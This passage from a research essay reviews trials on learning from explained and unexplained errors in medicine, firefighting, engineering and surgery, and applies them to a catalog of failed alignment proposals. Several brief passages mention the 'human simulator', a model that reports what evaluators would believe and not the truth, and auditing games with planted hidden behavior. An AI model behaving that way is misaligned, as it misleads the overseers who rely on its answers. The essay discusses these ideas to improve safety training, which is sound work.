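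A teacher could still end the lesson with a diagnosis. Trainees would spend an hour inventing ways to get an honest answer about the diamond, and many of their plans would probably rely on evaluators' judgments somewhere. The teacher would then introduce the human simulator, a model that predicts what a human observer would believe, and check which plans would reward it. Friedl and colleagues' theorems could replace the formula, since they are an established result that trainees could not be expected to find alone. The lesson might teach trainees to recognize a family of bad plans, but it would leave them without a good one, and the experiments on productive failure have not tested lessons that end this way.

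Narrower problems with known answers, such as auditing games, would allow the full productive-failure design. Trainees could plan and run their own audits and, after missing the planted behavior, compare their work with an audit that found it.

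## Randomized trials in medical, teacher and firefighter training

Diagnosing a patient is more like judging an alignment proposal than dividing fractions is, because the evidence is incomplete, several explanations may fit it, and a step that looks sensible can still be wrong. Researchers in Munich and their colleagues have run a series of trials in which medical students study someone else's diagnostic mistakes. Two of these trials varied the mistakes and the explanations of them separately, so they can show whether students learn from a mistake itself or from its explanation.

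### Mistakes with and without explanations

Kopp, Stark and Fischer (2008), in *Fostering diagnostic knowledge through computer-supported, case-based worked examples*, randomly assigned 153 medical students to four versions of a computer lesson on high blood pressure, each made up of worked examples of diagnoses. Two versions contained errors. One version with errors and one without came with elaborated feedback, which explained the reasoning. The other two came with verdict-only feedback, which gave the correct result but no reasons.

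*Case-based learning with worked examples fosters medical students' diagnostic competence* (Kopp, 2009) describes a second trial with the same design, in which 124 students worked through six more complex cases about an overactive thyroid. The pattern was the same in both trials.

| | Elaborated feedback | Verdict-only feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with errors | Students learned the most | Errors impaired learning |
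| Cases without errors | Students learned less than with explained errors | Students learned more than with unexplained errors |

So the same mistakes could help or harm, depending on whether notes explain them. This may be why experiments on wrong examples disagree so often. Suppose, for illustration, that errors raise scores by 0.4 standard deviations when they are explained and lower scores by 0.4 when they are not. If two-thirds of the studies in a pool explained the errors, the average effect would be about 0.13, almost exactly what Alemdag and colleagues found in their meta-analysis, though neither kind of lesson would have an effect that small.

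In the thyroid trial, elaborated feedback improved every kind of knowledge tested. The harm from unexplained errors was clearest in students' knowledge of what to do next with a patient and the purpose of each step, and less clear on the multiple-choice test of concepts. A program that evaluated its catalog with a multiple-choice quiz could therefore miss this harm.

If the groups were equal in size, each version of the lesson had about 38 students in the first trial and 31 in the second. Trials of this size can reliably detect a difference between two versions only if it is at least about 0.64 standard deviations in the first trial and 0.71 in the second. Finding the pattern twice makes a fluke less likely, but the true effects may be smaller than the observed ones. Both trials came from the same research group, so a replication by another team would be valuable.

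There is less evidence that the benefit lasts. Kopp and colleagues compared the scores of 52 of their participants with those of 145 non-participants on a regular multiple-choice test, and concluded that the lesson had lasting effects. But this comparison was not randomized, and students who join an experiment may be keener than those who don't. It also tested the lesson as a whole, so it can't show that the errors made the difference.

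### What a full explanation contains

A catalog's author needs to know what "elaborated" means in practice. Heitzmann (2013), in *Fostering Diagnostic Competence in Different Domains*, describes a later version of the lesson, in which a fictional student apprentice diagnoses patients with heart failure and makes mistakes. An experienced doctor then responds. One patient, Mr. Drexel, has collapsed, and a recording of his heart's electrical activity shows little out of the ordinary. The doctor's feedback on the apprentice's error has three layers:

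1. **The correction.** Take the patient's complaints seriously, especially since he has been fainting more often, and start further tests immediately.
2. **The strategy.** Listen to the heart and use ultrasound to rule out a faulty valve, then decide whether he needs intensive care.
3. **The background.** An enlarged, weakened heart muscle can cause slowly worsening breathlessness, and irregular heart rhythms often come with it.

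Notes on the diamond proposal could follow a similar plan, except that nobody can yet supply a full correction.

In *Enhancing diagnostic competence with self-explanation prompts and adaptable feedback*, Heitzmann, Fischer and colleagues (2015) used this lesson to test two ways of improving the presentation. All 103 medical students in the trial saw errors and had access to the full explanations. Half saw only the correction at first and could click to open the other two layers of the explanation, an arrangement called adaptable feedback. The others saw all three layers at once.

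Half the students also had to answer three questions in writing after each error, before they saw the doctor's response. They had to say what was wrong and what would have been right, which strategy would have prevented the error, and what theory supported the correct procedure. Heitzmann reports results for 98 students, excluding five who had not followed the instructions.

| Version of the lesson | Average study time, in minutes | Practical knowledge, out of 108 |
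|---|---|---|
| Written questions, layers on request | 60 | 41.6 |
| Written questions, all layers at once | 64 | 37.6 |
| No questions, layers on request | 27 | 39.9 |
| No questions, all layers at once | 28 | 39.5 |

Students who could choose their layers averaged 40.8, against 38.5 for the others, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Heitzmann and colleagues conclude that this choice seems to help. But the comparison of the two averages had a p-value of 0.038, above the stricter threshold of 0.025 that Heitzmann had set, and a test combining all the kinds of knowledge found no significant effect.

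There is still a plausible reason to put longer notes behind a click. Heitzmann reports that in an earlier study by Stark and Fischer, detailed feedback began to harm thinking and motivation later in the session. This resembles the expertise reversal effect.

### Extra exercises on the errors

The written questions more than doubled the time students spent on the lesson, from about 27 minutes to 62, yet average practical knowledge scores were almost identical (39.6 with the questions and 39.7 without). The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Its results are barely compatible with the benefit of 0.35 that Bisra found when comparing prompted learners with learners who received an explanation. That possible benefit is a weak reason to add 35 minutes to the lesson.

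In teacher training, *Worked examples with errors* (Heitzmann, Fischer and Fischer, 2017) tested the same combination of prompts to explain errors and adaptable feedback on 108 student teachers learning to diagnose classroom situations. The prompts impaired practical diagnostic knowledge, and they improved students' understanding of concepts only when combined with adaptable feedback. Heitzmann also found that prompts impaired practical knowledge among nursing students.

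Heitzmann's suggested explanation is that teachers and nurses have less scientific knowledge available to them than doctors do, and are less used to basing decisions on it. They therefore have little to draw on when asked to explain an error. If this is right, new alignment researchers would probably have the same problem, because their field is young and has few established results. But the explanation was proposed after the results were known, and the three professions differ in many other ways.

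Another medical trial tested lighter exercises. *Effects of problem-solving procedures in error-based learning* (2017) compared three groups that studied cases with errors. One group also answered multiple-choice questions about the errors, another analyzed the errors on its own, and the third did no extra exercises. The group with no exercises learned the most, although the researchers had expected the analysis to work best. *Fostering medical students' clinical reasoning by learning from errors*, by Klein, Otto and colleagues, appears to report the same trial. All three groups improved, but both kinds of exercise increased the mental effort of the lesson and interfered with learning among students who had little confidence in their abilities.

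These findings complicate the case for making trainees commit to a judgment before they read a note. Research on guessing and on getting stuck supports the idea, but the multiple-choice questions in this trial didn't help, even though they were a fairly light way of doing it. The benefits may take time to appear, as they did in the decimal experiments. Heitzmann's medical students took their final test straight after the lesson, so that trial could not have detected a delayed benefit. For now, a program should treat such exercises as something to test, and should probably keep them short.

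### Wrong cases against right ones

Every student in those follow-ups saw errors, so the follow-ups can't show whether errors teach better than successes. *Self-Regulated Learning with Case-Based Worked Examples* (Kopp, Stark and colleagues, 2009) made that comparison with medical students who directed their own study, as a trainee browsing a catalog would. Thirty students studied cases with errors and 31 studied correct cases. The students who saw errors did better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and a trial of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.72 standard deviations or more. The students who saw errors also found the work more demanding and thought they had learned less.

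Strobel (2016), in *Watching people fail*, compared wrong and right versions of video cases in a study of 121 medical students. In each of three videos, an actor playing a fellow student examined a patient with breathing trouble. The fellow student took the same history in both versions, but in the wrong one gave too much weight to the wrong symptoms and failed to follow up on other explanations. Some viewers also wrote feedback for the person in the video, while a separate group read a textbook chapter instead.

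Strobel then tested knowledge of how to diagnose patients separately from error detection, two abilities that most experiments measure together. The error-detection test used two written diagnoses with 28 places where an error could occur, 15 of which contained one. This test is among the closest equivalents in this research to asking trainees to find the flaws in a proposal. The table gives average scores on scales from 0 to 100.

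| What students did | Error detection | Diagnostic knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Watched wrong diagnoses | 49.2 | 73.3 |
| Watched correct diagnoses | 47.0 | 75.8 |
| Watched wrong diagnoses and wrote feedback | 44.9 | 67.8 |
| Watched correct diagnoses and wrote feedback | 35.7 | 69.4 |
| Read a textbook chapter | 42.5 | 70.9 |

Across the video groups, students who watched wrong diagnoses were better at detecting errors (p = 0.041). They were no better at diagnosis, and their average scores were slightly lower. Heemsoth and Heinze's fractions lessons had similarly mixed results. If the same happened in alignment, a catalog might make new researchers better at reviewing work but not at coming up with new ideas.

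The result for error detection is fragile, though. When all the outcomes were tested together, the wrong and right videos did not differ significantly (p = 0.19). Most of the advantage came from the students who wrote feedback, and the gap was only about two points among those who just watched. Writing feedback also lowered scores on error detection and on most of the knowledge tests, which is further evidence against adding exercises to examples.

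Strobel's second experiment doesn't fit well with the Munich trials of explained errors. All 134 students watched wrong diagnoses, and the four main groups gave feedback on them, either in writing or aloud. Two of those groups then received an expert's written comments, which made no difference to what they learned. Strobel suggests that the comments may have been redundant or badly timed. The experiment shows that adding an expert's note doesn't guarantee learning, but explanations may still help someone who has only read about a mistake, because these students had already criticized each diagnosis themselves. Students who gave their feedback aloud explained their criticisms more fully and learned more than those who wrote it, so a discussion might suit a catalog better than a worksheet.

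Some people may also learn from errors better than others do. Klopp, Stark and colleagues (2013), in *Psychological Factors Affecting Medical Students' Learning with Erroneous Worked Examples*, gave 72 medical students six cases with errors, then sorted the students by prior knowledge, fear of making mistakes, attitude to errors and tolerance of ambiguity. The groups differed in what they learned about concepts and about how to proceed with a patient. Because no students studied error-free cases, the results can't show which students would have learned more from successes.

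In *Do malpractice claim clinical case vignettes enhance diagnostic accuracy and acceptance*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2023) asked trainee general practitioners to rate how suitable two versions of the cases were for teaching. The trainees rated both versions about equally suitable, and more suitable for advanced learners than for novices. These ratings are evidence of what trainees will accept, which isn't always what teaches them most.

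### The same fire, managed well or badly

*Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance* (Joung, Hesketh and Neal, 2006) is one of the most direct tests of failures against successes. It studied 59 experienced firefighters who were training for incident command, the job of directing the response to a fire. They all read case studies of the same incidents, based on real events. One group read versions in which the commander made errors that had severe consequences, and the other read versions in which the commander avoided those errors and their consequences.

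Both groups read about the same incidents, so a difference in subject can't explain the result. A training program could copy this design by writing two accounts of the same audit, one in which the auditor overlooks the incriminating conversations and one in which the auditor reads them.

Joung and colleagues were interested in adaptive performance, or how well people cope when a situation changes or differs from those they have trained for. They found "some support" for the idea that people learn better from others' errors than from others' successes, but the trial was small. If the two groups were about equal in size, it could reliably have detected only a difference of about 0.73 standard deviations or more.

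The stories also differed in their endings, since only the version with the commander's errors ended badly. Readers may have remembered the errors because of the damage they caused, or paid closer attention once they saw that a story was heading for disaster. A third version, in which the commander makes the same errors but luck prevents any harm, would test this. This matters for alignment because most failed proposals have never hurt anyone. The fake diamond is a thought experiment, and it is unlikely to hold a reader's attention as strongly as a burning building holds a firefighter's.

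### Good and bad models in workplace training

Behavior modeling is a common way of teaching workplace skills, such as handling a complaint. Trainees watch someone perform the skill, then practice it themselves. In 1992, Timothy Baldwin compared good models alone with a mixture of good and bad ones in a course on assertive communication. Trainees who saw only good models were better at reproducing the behavior, while those who saw both kinds were better at applying it to new situations.

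In 2005, Paul Taylor, Darlene Russ-Eft and Daniel Chan pooled 117 studies of behavior modeling and found that trainees used more of the training on the job when the models had shown both effective and ineffective behavior. Much of this evidence comes from comparing different studies, which may have varied in other ways, so it is weaker evidence than Baldwin's experiment for the effect of the models themselves.

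Both findings support showing failures alongside successes, in line with the theories of contrast, but they provide little evidence about a catalog that contains only failures. Baldwin's result also suggests that the best mixture depends on the goal. Good examples alone may be enough to teach a standard procedure, such as running the company's usual audit, but a program has more reason to include bad ones if it is preparing people for proposals unlike any they have seen.

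### How close these trials come to alignment research

Renkl (2023), in *Using worked examples for ill-structured learning content*, groups medical diagnosis with tasks such as analyzing legal cases and finding mathematical proofs. No fixed procedure leads to the answer in these tasks, or in judging an alignment proposal. The learners in these trials were also adults preparing for skilled work or already doing it. For both reasons, the trials are better guides to alignment training than studies of lessons for ten-year-olds.

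However, these learners had more shared knowledge than many new alignment researchers would. Heitzmann's medical students were in their clinical years and had already studied how a healthy heart works. Joung and colleagues' firefighters could compare the fires in the stories with years of their own experience. A new alignment researcher may have no such background, so an explanation that suits these learners could be too brief.

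Medical students had to choose an examination, pick a drug or explain why a test made sense, and experts could grade their answers against accepted practice. These tasks are much more like judging whether an audit was sound than inventing a proposal, since none of the medical trials asked students to devise a new treatment.

Alignment catalogs differ most from the trials in their explanations. Heitzmann describes the successful notes in the two original trials as explaining both why a step was wrong and what the correct step was. Alignment catalogs can often explain only why a step was wrong. That explanation may matter more than the correction, because students with verdict-only feedback also learned the correct result and their errors still did harm. But the trials never tested an explanation without a correction, so a note that only explains the fake-diamond objection falls somewhere between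 the two kinds of feedback they tested.

A bare list of discredited proposals closely resembles the version of the lesson that impaired learning, so it is easier to judge. Programs without time to write explanations might do better to leave such a list out. Where somebody knows the right answer, as in an auditing game, they can write the full note.

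## Case teaching and failure reviews in engineering and medicine

Engineers and doctors taught from failures long before psychologists began testing the idea. They can often annotate a failure fully, because an investigation can establish what went wrong and what would have been right. Few people have checked whether this teaching works, and the Munich trials with medical students are unusual because they had control groups.

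### Learning from collapses

In 1985, Henry Petroski, an engineer at Duke University, made the best-known argument for studying engineering failures. He compared a design to a scientific hypothesis that the structure will withstand whatever loads it meets. A collapse refutes the hypothesis, but a bridge that stands doesn't prove it, since the bridge may never have met the wind that would bring it down. Christiano and colleagues apply similar logic to alignment proposals, but they treat an imagined failure as enough to refute one.

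Petroski also argued that success can mislead. Engineers who copy a design that works tend to make it longer, lighter or cheaper, and they may not notice when they have used up its margin of safety. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had a much more slender deck than earlier suspension bridges, and in 1940 it twisted apart in a moderate wind, four months after opening. In 1977, Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker noticed that major bridge failures had come about 30 years apart since the 1840s. Perhaps it takes that long for a new generation to inherit a design without learning the reasons for its limits.

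If so, newcomers can learn a lot from old failures. But the pattern comes from about five bridges, and people who look for a regular interval after the fact can often find one. Petroski's other evidence is case histories chosen to illustrate the argument. These histories also don't favor teaching failures alone, because a student can't see what was wrong with the Tacoma Narrows deck without knowing about the sturdier bridges before it.

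Norbert Delatte, a civil engineer, has brought case studies of collapses into ordinary engineering courses rather than a separate class on failure. Delatte's 2009 collection groups its cases by subject, so an instructor in soil mechanics or steel design can pick one that fits the week's topic. Students then study the failure around the same time as the theory that explains it.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

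Teachers often use the case of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where two walkways fell into a crowded lobby in July 1981 and killed 114 people. The walkways hung one above the other from steel rods. In the original drawings, each rod ran from the ceiling through a beam of the upper walkway and down to the lower one, with a nut under each beam to hold it up. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, one running from the ceiling to the upper beam and the other hanging from that beam to hold the lower walkway.

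To see the problem with the change, a student has to work out the load at each connection. The change looks harmless because the same amount of steel rod holds up the same two walkways. Let W be the load that each walkway puts on one line of rods.

| Place | Original drawing | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Rod at the ceiling | 2W | 2W |
| Nut under the upper beam | W | 2W |
| Nut under the lower beam | W | W |

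In the original design, the rod carried the lower walkway directly. After the change, the lower walkway hung from the upper one, so the nut under the upper beam had to support both. Similarly, if two people hang from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles, the upper person's hands must hold twice as much weight, even though the total load on the rope is the same.

The engineers approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the connection could bear this load. Investigators at the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, later found that the connection could bear only about 30% of the load that the city's building code required.

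They also found that the original connection would have reached only about 60% of the capacity the code required, though it would probably have held the crowd that night. A note saying only that the new rods caused the collapse would therefore leave students thinking that the original was sound. The two drawings differ in a single feature, as a near miss and its positive example should, but neither is a positive example. A teacher would have to add a third drawing, of a connection that meets the code.

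The case also has a lesson about responsibility, because each firm could assume the other had checked the connection. A student who learns only about the nut might miss this, but without that technical detail the student might still approve the drawing. Students may also copy features of a flawed design they have studied, a risk that other experiments have tested directly.

### The morbidity and mortality conference

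Doctors have a regular meeting for discussing failures, the morbidity and mortality conference, at which a hospital department reviews recent deaths and complications. Formats vary, but a conference typically goes like this:

1. Someone in the department selects a case in which a patient died or came to harm.
2. A doctor who was involved, often a trainee, reconstructs what happened from the patient's records.
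3. The doctor presents the case to colleagues, who ask what the team knew at each point and what else it could have done.
4. The presenter summarizes research on the problem.
5. The group discusses whether the harm was preventable, and whether it came from a decision, a lack of knowledge or a fault in the system, such as a poor handover between shifts.
6. Someone takes responsibility for a change and reports back later.

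Departments don't always reach the last step, and some barely reach the fifth. In 2003, Edgar Pierluissi and colleagues reported on 332 case discussions observed at four American teaching hospitals. When an error had harmed a patient, surgeons discussed it as an error about three-quarters of the time, and internal medicine doctors only about half the time. Discussion leaders rarely said outright that they were talking about an error, so a trainee could easily have taken such a case for bad luck.

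At the conference, the presenter learns from their own failure in front of colleagues, while everyone else learns from someone else's. A written catalog offers only the audience's experience, and it leaves out their questions. But a catalog's author can choose the most instructive failure of the past ten years instead of the most serious one of the past month.

Medical schools also use case-based learning, in which small groups of students work through a patient's case with a tutor. Most of these cases are not failures, so the method can help show whether teaching through examples works, but not whether the examples should include mistakes.

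### What evaluations measure

Evaluations of this teaching can measure whether people liked it, whether they know more, whether they behave differently at work, and whether patients do better. Satisfaction is the easiest to measure and the least informative. In 2012, Jill Thistlethwaite and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on case-based learning in the health professions. Students overwhelmingly enjoyed it and thought it helped them learn, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether they learned more than with other methods.

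Evaluations of failure teaching in engineering have also relied heavily on students' opinions. Some studies of morbidity and mortality conferences test knowledge as well. Erica Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2013 that presentations and quiz scores improved after a surgery department adopted a standard format, but they compared results before and after the change, so they can't rule out other causes. Few evaluations have a control group, and even fewer track patient outcomes.

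Recent studies still have these weaknesses. *Effects of a 60-Minute Lecture About Diagnostic Errors for Medical Students* (Yamashita, Tago and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 83 students at Saga University in Japan just before and after the lecture. On a five-point scale, the students' average rating of their familiarity with diagnostic errors rose from 1.9 to 4.5. They also became less likely to think making such an error is embarrassing (2.8 to 2.0) or that doctors who make one should be blamed (2.5 to 1.9).

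The next day, the students answered an exam question about what had contributed to an error in an invented case, and they named 5.6 factors on average. They hadn't answered a similar question before the lecture, and there was no comparison group, so we don't know how many they would have named without it. Almost all of them listed difficulty communicating with a consultant and the doctor's tiredness, which they may have been able to identify without the lecture.

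Another survey result is harder to interpret. Students' agreement that a specialist's diagnosis is more likely to be correct than a non-specialist's fell from 3.5 to 2.2. Yamashita and colleagues take this as a sign that the students realized anyone can make a mistake. But specialists can make mistakes and still be right more often than other doctors, so some students may have drawn a false conclusion from an hour of true stories about failure. The survey results don't show which lesson the students learned.

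*The Misdiagnosis Tracker* (Mutlak, Saqer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated something closer to an annotated catalog. Over six weeks, 65 final-year students from three London medical schools analyzed 20 diagnostic errors in small teams, then discussed them with clinical teachers. The students rated themselves before and after on a five-point scale.

| Self-rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in diagnostic reasoning | 3.0 | 4.4 |
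| Awareness of cognitive bias | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Recognition of unusual symptoms | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Recognition of faults in the system | 3.2 | 4.7 |

Mutlak and colleagues report effect sizes between 2.06 and 2.63. The smallest is about 15 times the benefit that Alemdag and colleagues found when they pooled experiments on wrong examples. The most likely explanation is that the numbers measure different things. The students in Mutlak's study had volunteered because they were interested in diagnosis, and they knew what the course was meant to improve. After six weeks on cognitive bias, they would naturally report being more aware of it, but they never took a test of whether they could diagnose patients better.

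The researchers say they had no control group because the course was part of the whole curriculum and because it would have been unethical to withhold teaching already shown to be beneficial. Neither reason is very convincing, since they recruited participants by email and were trying to find out whether the course was beneficial. They could have given half the volunteers the course six weeks later and tested everyone in between. A better design for comparing failures with successes would have had half the teams study the same 20 patients with the correct diagnosis.

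### Surgeons and their patients' deaths

Patient outcomes are the hardest results to obtain, but *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) used surgeons' records to study them. It analyzed 6,516 heart bypass operations by 71 surgeons in Massachusetts over ten years. The surgeons used a fairly new technique that let them operate while the heart was still beating. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in the hospital afterward, which happened about 3% of the time.

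The researchers estimated how the risk of death changed with the number of past successes and failures, both the surgeon's own and those of other surgeons at the same hospital. They adjusted for patients' health, the date, and lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals. The table converts their estimates into the change in the odds of death associated with one more past operation of each kind. The p-values are calculated from the reported standard errors.

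| One more past operation | Change in the odds of death | p |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's own failure | +19% | 0.03 |
| Surgeon's own success | −0.7% | 0.04 |
| Colleague's failure | −3.5% | 0.07 |
| Colleague's success | −0.02% | 0.91 |

Surgeons did worse after their own failures and better after their own successes. They seemed to do better after colleagues' failures, while colleagues' successes made almost no difference. Each of a surgeon's own successes helped only slightly, but at a 3% death rate a surgeon has about 32 successes for every failure. Together, those successes lower the odds of death by about 21%, which slightly outweighs the harm from the failure, so surgeons still improved with experience overall.

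KC and colleagues attribute the pattern to how people explain events. Surgeons may blame their own failures on bad luck or a very sick patient, and so see nothing to change. When a colleague's patient dies, they are more likely to blame the colleague's decisions and try to avoid making the same ones. The data can't test this explanation because nobody recorded what the surgeons thought.

The finding that surgeons benefit from colleagues' failures best supports a catalog, but it is also the least certain. Its p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, as is the p-value for the comparison between colleagues' failures and successes (p = 0.08). The paper uses a looser threshold of 0.10. The estimated effect of colleagues' failures also changed sign when the researchers added a term combining a surgeon's own successes with colleagues' successes, although the new estimate was not significantly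 different from zero.

There is also no record of what surgeons learned about each other's failures. They may have discussed a death in detail at a morbidity and mortality conference, or never heard of it. A hospital might also have changed its equipment or its choice of patients after a death, which would improve everyone's results even if no surgeon had learned anything. Failures at other hospitals had no significant effect, so the benefit, if real, probably came from something within the hospital. That is discouraging for a catalog of failures from many organizations, unless its notes include what local colleagues would have heard.

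Successes seemed to make failures less harmful. In one version of the analysis, each of a surgeon's own failures changes the logarithm of the odds of death by

0.521 − 0.00189 × (number of past successes)

Taken literally, each additional failure is associated with worse results until the surgeon has about 276 successes, and with better results after that. The 71 surgeons averaged only about 92 operations each in the data, so most never reached that point. The pattern fits the idea that people need to know what success looks like before they can learn from failure. But there were only roughly 200 deaths in the dataset, or about three per surgeon, so the exact turning point is unreliable.

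KC and colleagues wonder whether the results would change where failure is common and success is rare, as in the search for a cure for cancer. Alignment research is closer to that situation. A new alignment researcher may have no successes to compare with a failure, while a surgeon whose patient dies has dozens.

### Whether the surgeons' data can be trusted

In 2023, Data Colada, a blog run by researchers who investigate suspicious data, published evidence against four other papers by Francesca Gino, one of the surgeon study's three authors. An internal Harvard investigation found that Gino's research on lying and cheating used falsified data, according to *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (Carapezza, 2025). Gino denies wrongdoing and sued the university.

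Chavez (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* that a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's claims in November 2026. The ruling did not decide whether Gino had committed misconduct. She has since asked the judge to reconsider her breach-of-contract claim, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*.

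None of this shows whether the surgeons' data are reliable. The journal's page for *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* carries no retraction notice, but no independent confirmation of the data appears to be public either. The closest thing to reassurance comes from Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint papers. Its entry *Maintaining Beliefs In The Face Of Negative News* covers a 2018 paper by the same three people, and in it Bradley Staats states that Gino did not collect, analyze or review the field study's data. But that is a different paper, and the project doesn't vet contributors' statements. A program should treat the 2013 result as plausible but still in need of an independent check.

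### When failures stop helping

A 2024 study by Sunkee Lee and Jisoo Park addresses part of the same question with different surgeons. It analyzed bypass operations by 307 surgeons in California between 2003 and 2018. Davis explains in *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning* that surgeons' performance improved as their own failures accumulated, up to a point, and then declined. The decline came later for surgeons with elite training, certified expertise or a specialization.

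Early failures were associated with better performance in the California study but worse performance in the Massachusetts study. The Massachusetts surgeons were learning a new technique, which may have made it harder to tell what had gone wrong. In both studies, a long run of a surgeon's own failures was associated with poor results. Lee and Park suggest that each failure gives a surgeon more to learn from but also weakens the motivation to learn, and that the second effect eventually outweighs the first.

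Colleagues may reduce the harm that failure does. Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos (2020), in *The effect of failure on performance over time*, found that recent failures harmed later performance in heart surgery, but less so when surgeons worked in familiar teams.

All of this evidence concerns failures that people live through. Reading about a failed training method is unlikely to shake anyone's confidence as much as a patient's death, and Davis reports that Lee and Park expect weaker emotional effects where less is at stake. The surgeon studies are a reason to be careful about exercises in which trainees' own proposals fail week after week. They provide much less evidence about how many of other people's failures a trainee can usefully read about, and none about whether notes would change that number.

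### Knowing how the story ends

Whoever writes the notes on a failure already knows the outcome. This can distort the notes, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

Robert Caplan and colleagues showed in 1991 that an outcome can strongly affect expert judgment. They asked 112 anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

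In 2017, Laura Zwaan and colleagues tested how physicians apply cognitive bias labels, which often appear in notes on medical errors. They gave 37 physicians eight cases and a list of biases, such as settling on a diagnosis too early, and asked which biases each case showed. Half the cases had outcomes that implied the diagnosis was right, and half had outcomes that implied it was wrong. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong.

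They also disagreed about which biases were present. Zwaan and colleagues measured agreement with the kappa statistic, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044. If any one of these physicians had annotated a catalog's cases, its readers would have learned bias labels that the next physician would not have agreed with.

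*The Misdiagnosis Tracker* reports that cognitive errors contributed to 65% of the misdiagnoses. However, the students knew that every case was a misdiagnosis, and the teachers had written some of the cases to illustrate bias. The figure therefore reflects how the course's designers and students understood the cases, and doesn't measure how often bias causes errors in practice.

A note is less vulnerable to hindsight if readers can check it without knowing how the case turned out. An engineer who has never heard of the Hyatt Regency can calculate from the drawings that the nut carries 2W. Similarly, a reader who doesn't know the proposal was rejected can check that the human simulator earns at least as much reward as the direct translator. A note saying that the proposal's designers were overconfident, or should have seen the objection coming, is more vulnerable, much like the physicians'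 lists of biases. An editor could test such a note by giving the proposal to a few researchers who don't know it was rejected and seeing whether they find the same fault.

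## Experiments on how studying failures can backfire

Readers may draw the wrong lesson from a failure even when the note explaining it is accurate. The Munich trials showed that unexplained errors can impair learning, and experiments on design, memory and feedback suggest that explained errors carry risks too. People may copy a flaw they have just read about, keep relying on a claim after learning it is false, or stop paying attention when told they got something wrong.

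### Copying the flaw

In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith gave engineers design problems such as a disposable, spill-proof coffee cup. The brief, reproduced in cmudrc's *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, ruled out straws and mouthpieces. Half the participants also saw a sketch of an example cup that had both. These participants used the sketch's features more often than those who had only the brief, even when told to avoid particular faults. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation. *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* (Perttula and Liikkanen, 2006) notes that it appeared on four different problems and among experienced designers.

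Other researchers then had trouble reproducing the fixation effect. *Fixation Effects* (Purcell, Williams and colleagues, 1993) found clear fixation only when the designers came from the same discipline as the original participants and saw the original example. The paper suggests that people may copy examples built on principles from their own field. If so, a catalog of flawed training methods would pose more risk to experienced machine learning engineers than to complete newcomers.

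However, Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005), in *Following the wrong footsteps*, found fixation in people with no design expertise. They randomly assigned 89 undergraduates to three groups. One saw no example, one saw a flawed example with a description of its problems, and one saw the same example with instructions to avoid its problems. Students who read about the problems but weren't told to avoid them tended to copy the example, including its flaws. Instructions to avoid the flaws reduced the copying. In an earlier report on the same experiment, *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving* (2003), Chrysikou and Weisberg wrote that the instructions eliminated the effect. A second experiment with 60 people gave similar results.

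A catalog's notes mostly describe problems, so they may also need an explicit instruction. "Don't use a straw" is easy to follow, but a trainee told not to treat "true" and "judged true by evaluators" as the same thing could still do so without noticing, for example by replacing the evaluators with a second model trained on their judgments.

A larger experiment casts doubt on such instructions. In *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*, Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly asked 303 first-year engineering students at Cambridge how growing children could avoid needing a series of larger bicycles. Most students saw an example, either a bicycle with swappable parts or one with telescoping parts, and some of them also received an instruction about using its features. The students then had ten minutes to write down ideas. The table gives the results for the bicycle with swappable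 parts.

| What students received | Ideas per student | Share of ideas that were bicycles | Example's features per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 2.39 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Example, with copying forbidden | 1.50 | 85% | 0.12 |
| Example, with copying discouraged | 1.30 | 89% | 0.30 |
| Example, with no instruction | 1.48 | 90% | 0.15 |
| Example, with copying encouraged | 1.41 | 95% | 1.00 |
| Example, with copying required | 1.54 | 84% | 1.43 |

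Telling students not to copy made no significant difference. There was hardly any copying to prevent in this case, since students who received no instruction used few of the example's features. There was more to prevent with the telescoping bicycle, where students who received no instruction used 0.84 features per idea, but forbidding or discouraging copying still didn't help. Neither example was deliberately flawed, so students' only reason to avoid its features was that they had been told to. The result therefore doesn't directly contradict Chrysikou and Weisberg's.

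The loss of variety is more worrying. Students who saw no example came up with about one idea each that wasn't a bicycle. Those who saw the bicycle with swappable parts came up with only about one such idea for every six students, whatever instructions they were given. A trainee who has just read the diamond proposal might similarly avoid its flaw but think only of other ways to question the model, never of examining its internal structure.

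The time students took to record each idea explains part of the fall in the number of ideas. *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments* (Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues, 2017) reanalyzes three experiments. In two of them, students who saw no example wrote more ideas as text alone. Students who had seen an annotated sketch drew more detailed ideas, which takes longer.

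Examples could also reduce variety without misleading anyone. Perttula and Liikkanen point out that if an example shows an idea people would have had anyway, it uses up one of their easiest answers. In an earlier experiment of theirs, participants who saw examples at the start explored fewer kinds of solution than those who saw them after 20 minutes of work. This supports having trainees sketch their own plans before they open a catalog. They should probably sketch several, because new engineers who work without examples tend to stick to their first idea, according to the University of Michigan's *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas* (2020).

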